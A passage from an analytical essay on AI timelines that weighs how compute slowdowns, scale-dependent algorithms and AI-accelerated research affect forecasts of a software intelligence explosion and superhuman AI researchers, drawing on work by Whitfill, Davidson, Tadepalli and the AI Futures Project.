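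Limited hardware can also push developers towards methods that need less of it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites DeepSeek, which had trouble getting enough chips and found ways to reach frontier performance without frontier compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if known methods keep improving as training runs grow, restricting research on algorithms will do little unless governments also restrict compute.

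A shortage of compute also leaves less for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast around this. They used METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Their model has two parts:

Y = F(AC)

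dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute, and A is how efficiently the algorithms use compute. β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra experiments help. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If training and experiments take steady shares of a growing compute total, the growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving compute growth therefore lengthens the horizon's doubling time from seven months to fourteen.

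For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028.

| Tasks that AI can do | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week long, with 50% success | 2 years |
| One month long, with 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One month long, with 80% success | 7 years |

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

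Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out research labour, so it can't produce progress that AI systems drive by doing research on their own. They tried adding human researchers, but not AI ones, and halving compute growth still cut the growth of the time horizon by 45%. They also tested one prediction on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the horizon rose with compute along a fairly straight line on a logarithmic graph, though it flattened slightly at the top.

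More recent progress is harder to fit to the model. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. If the horizon grows strictly in proportion to compute, a drop in doubling time from seven months to four requires compute growth to have risen from, say, threefold a year to nearly sevenfold. A change in how developers use compute, such as heavier reinforcement learning, seems a likelier explanation, but the model doesn't account for such changes.

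### Davidson's reply

Davidson accepts that scale-dependent methods make a software intelligence explosion less likely. This is a runaway acceleration in which AI improves its own software while hardware barely grows. But he thinks the effect is small. Many models of such an explosion depend on a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of improvement is more than enough to produce the next, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Scale-dependent methods inflate the numerator of r, because past gains came partly from bigger training runs, which wouldn't be possible in an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

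Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. If the benefit rises steadily, it grows about 1.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A laboratory that waits until its runs are a thousand times larger to measure the method will overstate the original gain more than twofold. If it measures once its runs have tripled, it overstates the gain by only 13%. The method then becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so later growth in its benefit no longer counts as progress. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods every few months, which would keep the error small.

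His other invented example, described earlier, compares models a year apart. The usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of 3.3-fold. Holding compute fixed lowers the gain to 2.5-fold, which reduces the growth rate by about a quarter. A reduction of that size matters more when r is close to 1. If research inputs tripled over the same year, r would fall from 1.10 to 0.83, and the forecast would change from an explosion to a slowdown.

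Current estimates are about that close. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that an explosion would need. AI has to become able to do more of the research tasks, and it has to do them with less compute. He estimates a ratio like r for each, and gets 3.45 for the first but only 1.07 for the second, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion happened in 49% of his simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

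Davidson's correction could therefore decide the matter, but it is much smaller than the uncertainty about efficiency itself. The bias may also be far larger in estimates of past progress that span a decade, such as Ho and colleagues' figures for 2012 to 2023, than in a company's internal records. Davidson wants AI companies to publish how their new methods perform at last year's scale, which would show how large the bias is. Even with those results, Tadepalli's model would still leave out shortages of training and experiment compute, either of which could stop an explosion that his calculation allows.

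### Forecasts in late 2026

In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published some of the shortest timelines yet in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All of the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a system would be good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI.

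Their main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributed perhaps 80% of a doubling in pace to AI, or a 1.7-fold speedup on a logarithmic scale. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup that large by November.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in research taste, or judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
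| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date because it lets AI speed up the research that produces better AI. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later. The five methods share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

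The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), explains one such extrapolation, for the arrival of an automated coder. This is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the gain starts at 0.2 and the date is a year later.

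Kokotajlo's overall median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Eli Lifland, using much the same evidence, had a median of January 2030 in August.

These forecasts assume that AI can do most of what human researchers do, and that experiments won't hold it back much. Under Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute unchanged, AI would have to make researchers 2.6 times as productive to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold. If Tadepalli is right that much of the speedup comes from extra experiment compute, AI's own contribution is closer to 1.4-fold, and forecasts based on 1.7 give dates that are too early. The dates would also be too early if labour and compute were strong complements.

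The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and its simple extrapolations need recent rates of progress to continue. An ordinary slowdown in compute spending would make little difference to a 2027 forecast, because OpenAI doesn't project one until about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues forecast later dates mostly because they assume that AI labour can't speed up research without more compute. But if the AI Futures Project's milestones slip by a few years, slower compute growth could delay them further.

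The forecasts also assume that today's architectures will be enough, or that AI will find whatever improvements they need. Extending the trend in research judgement from one Claude model to the next gives a date only if that judgement keeps improving until it matches that of the best human researchers. If it levels off and the missing part is an algorithm like the one Byrnes describes, forecasters can't use the trend or the amount of compute to predict when somebody will find it.
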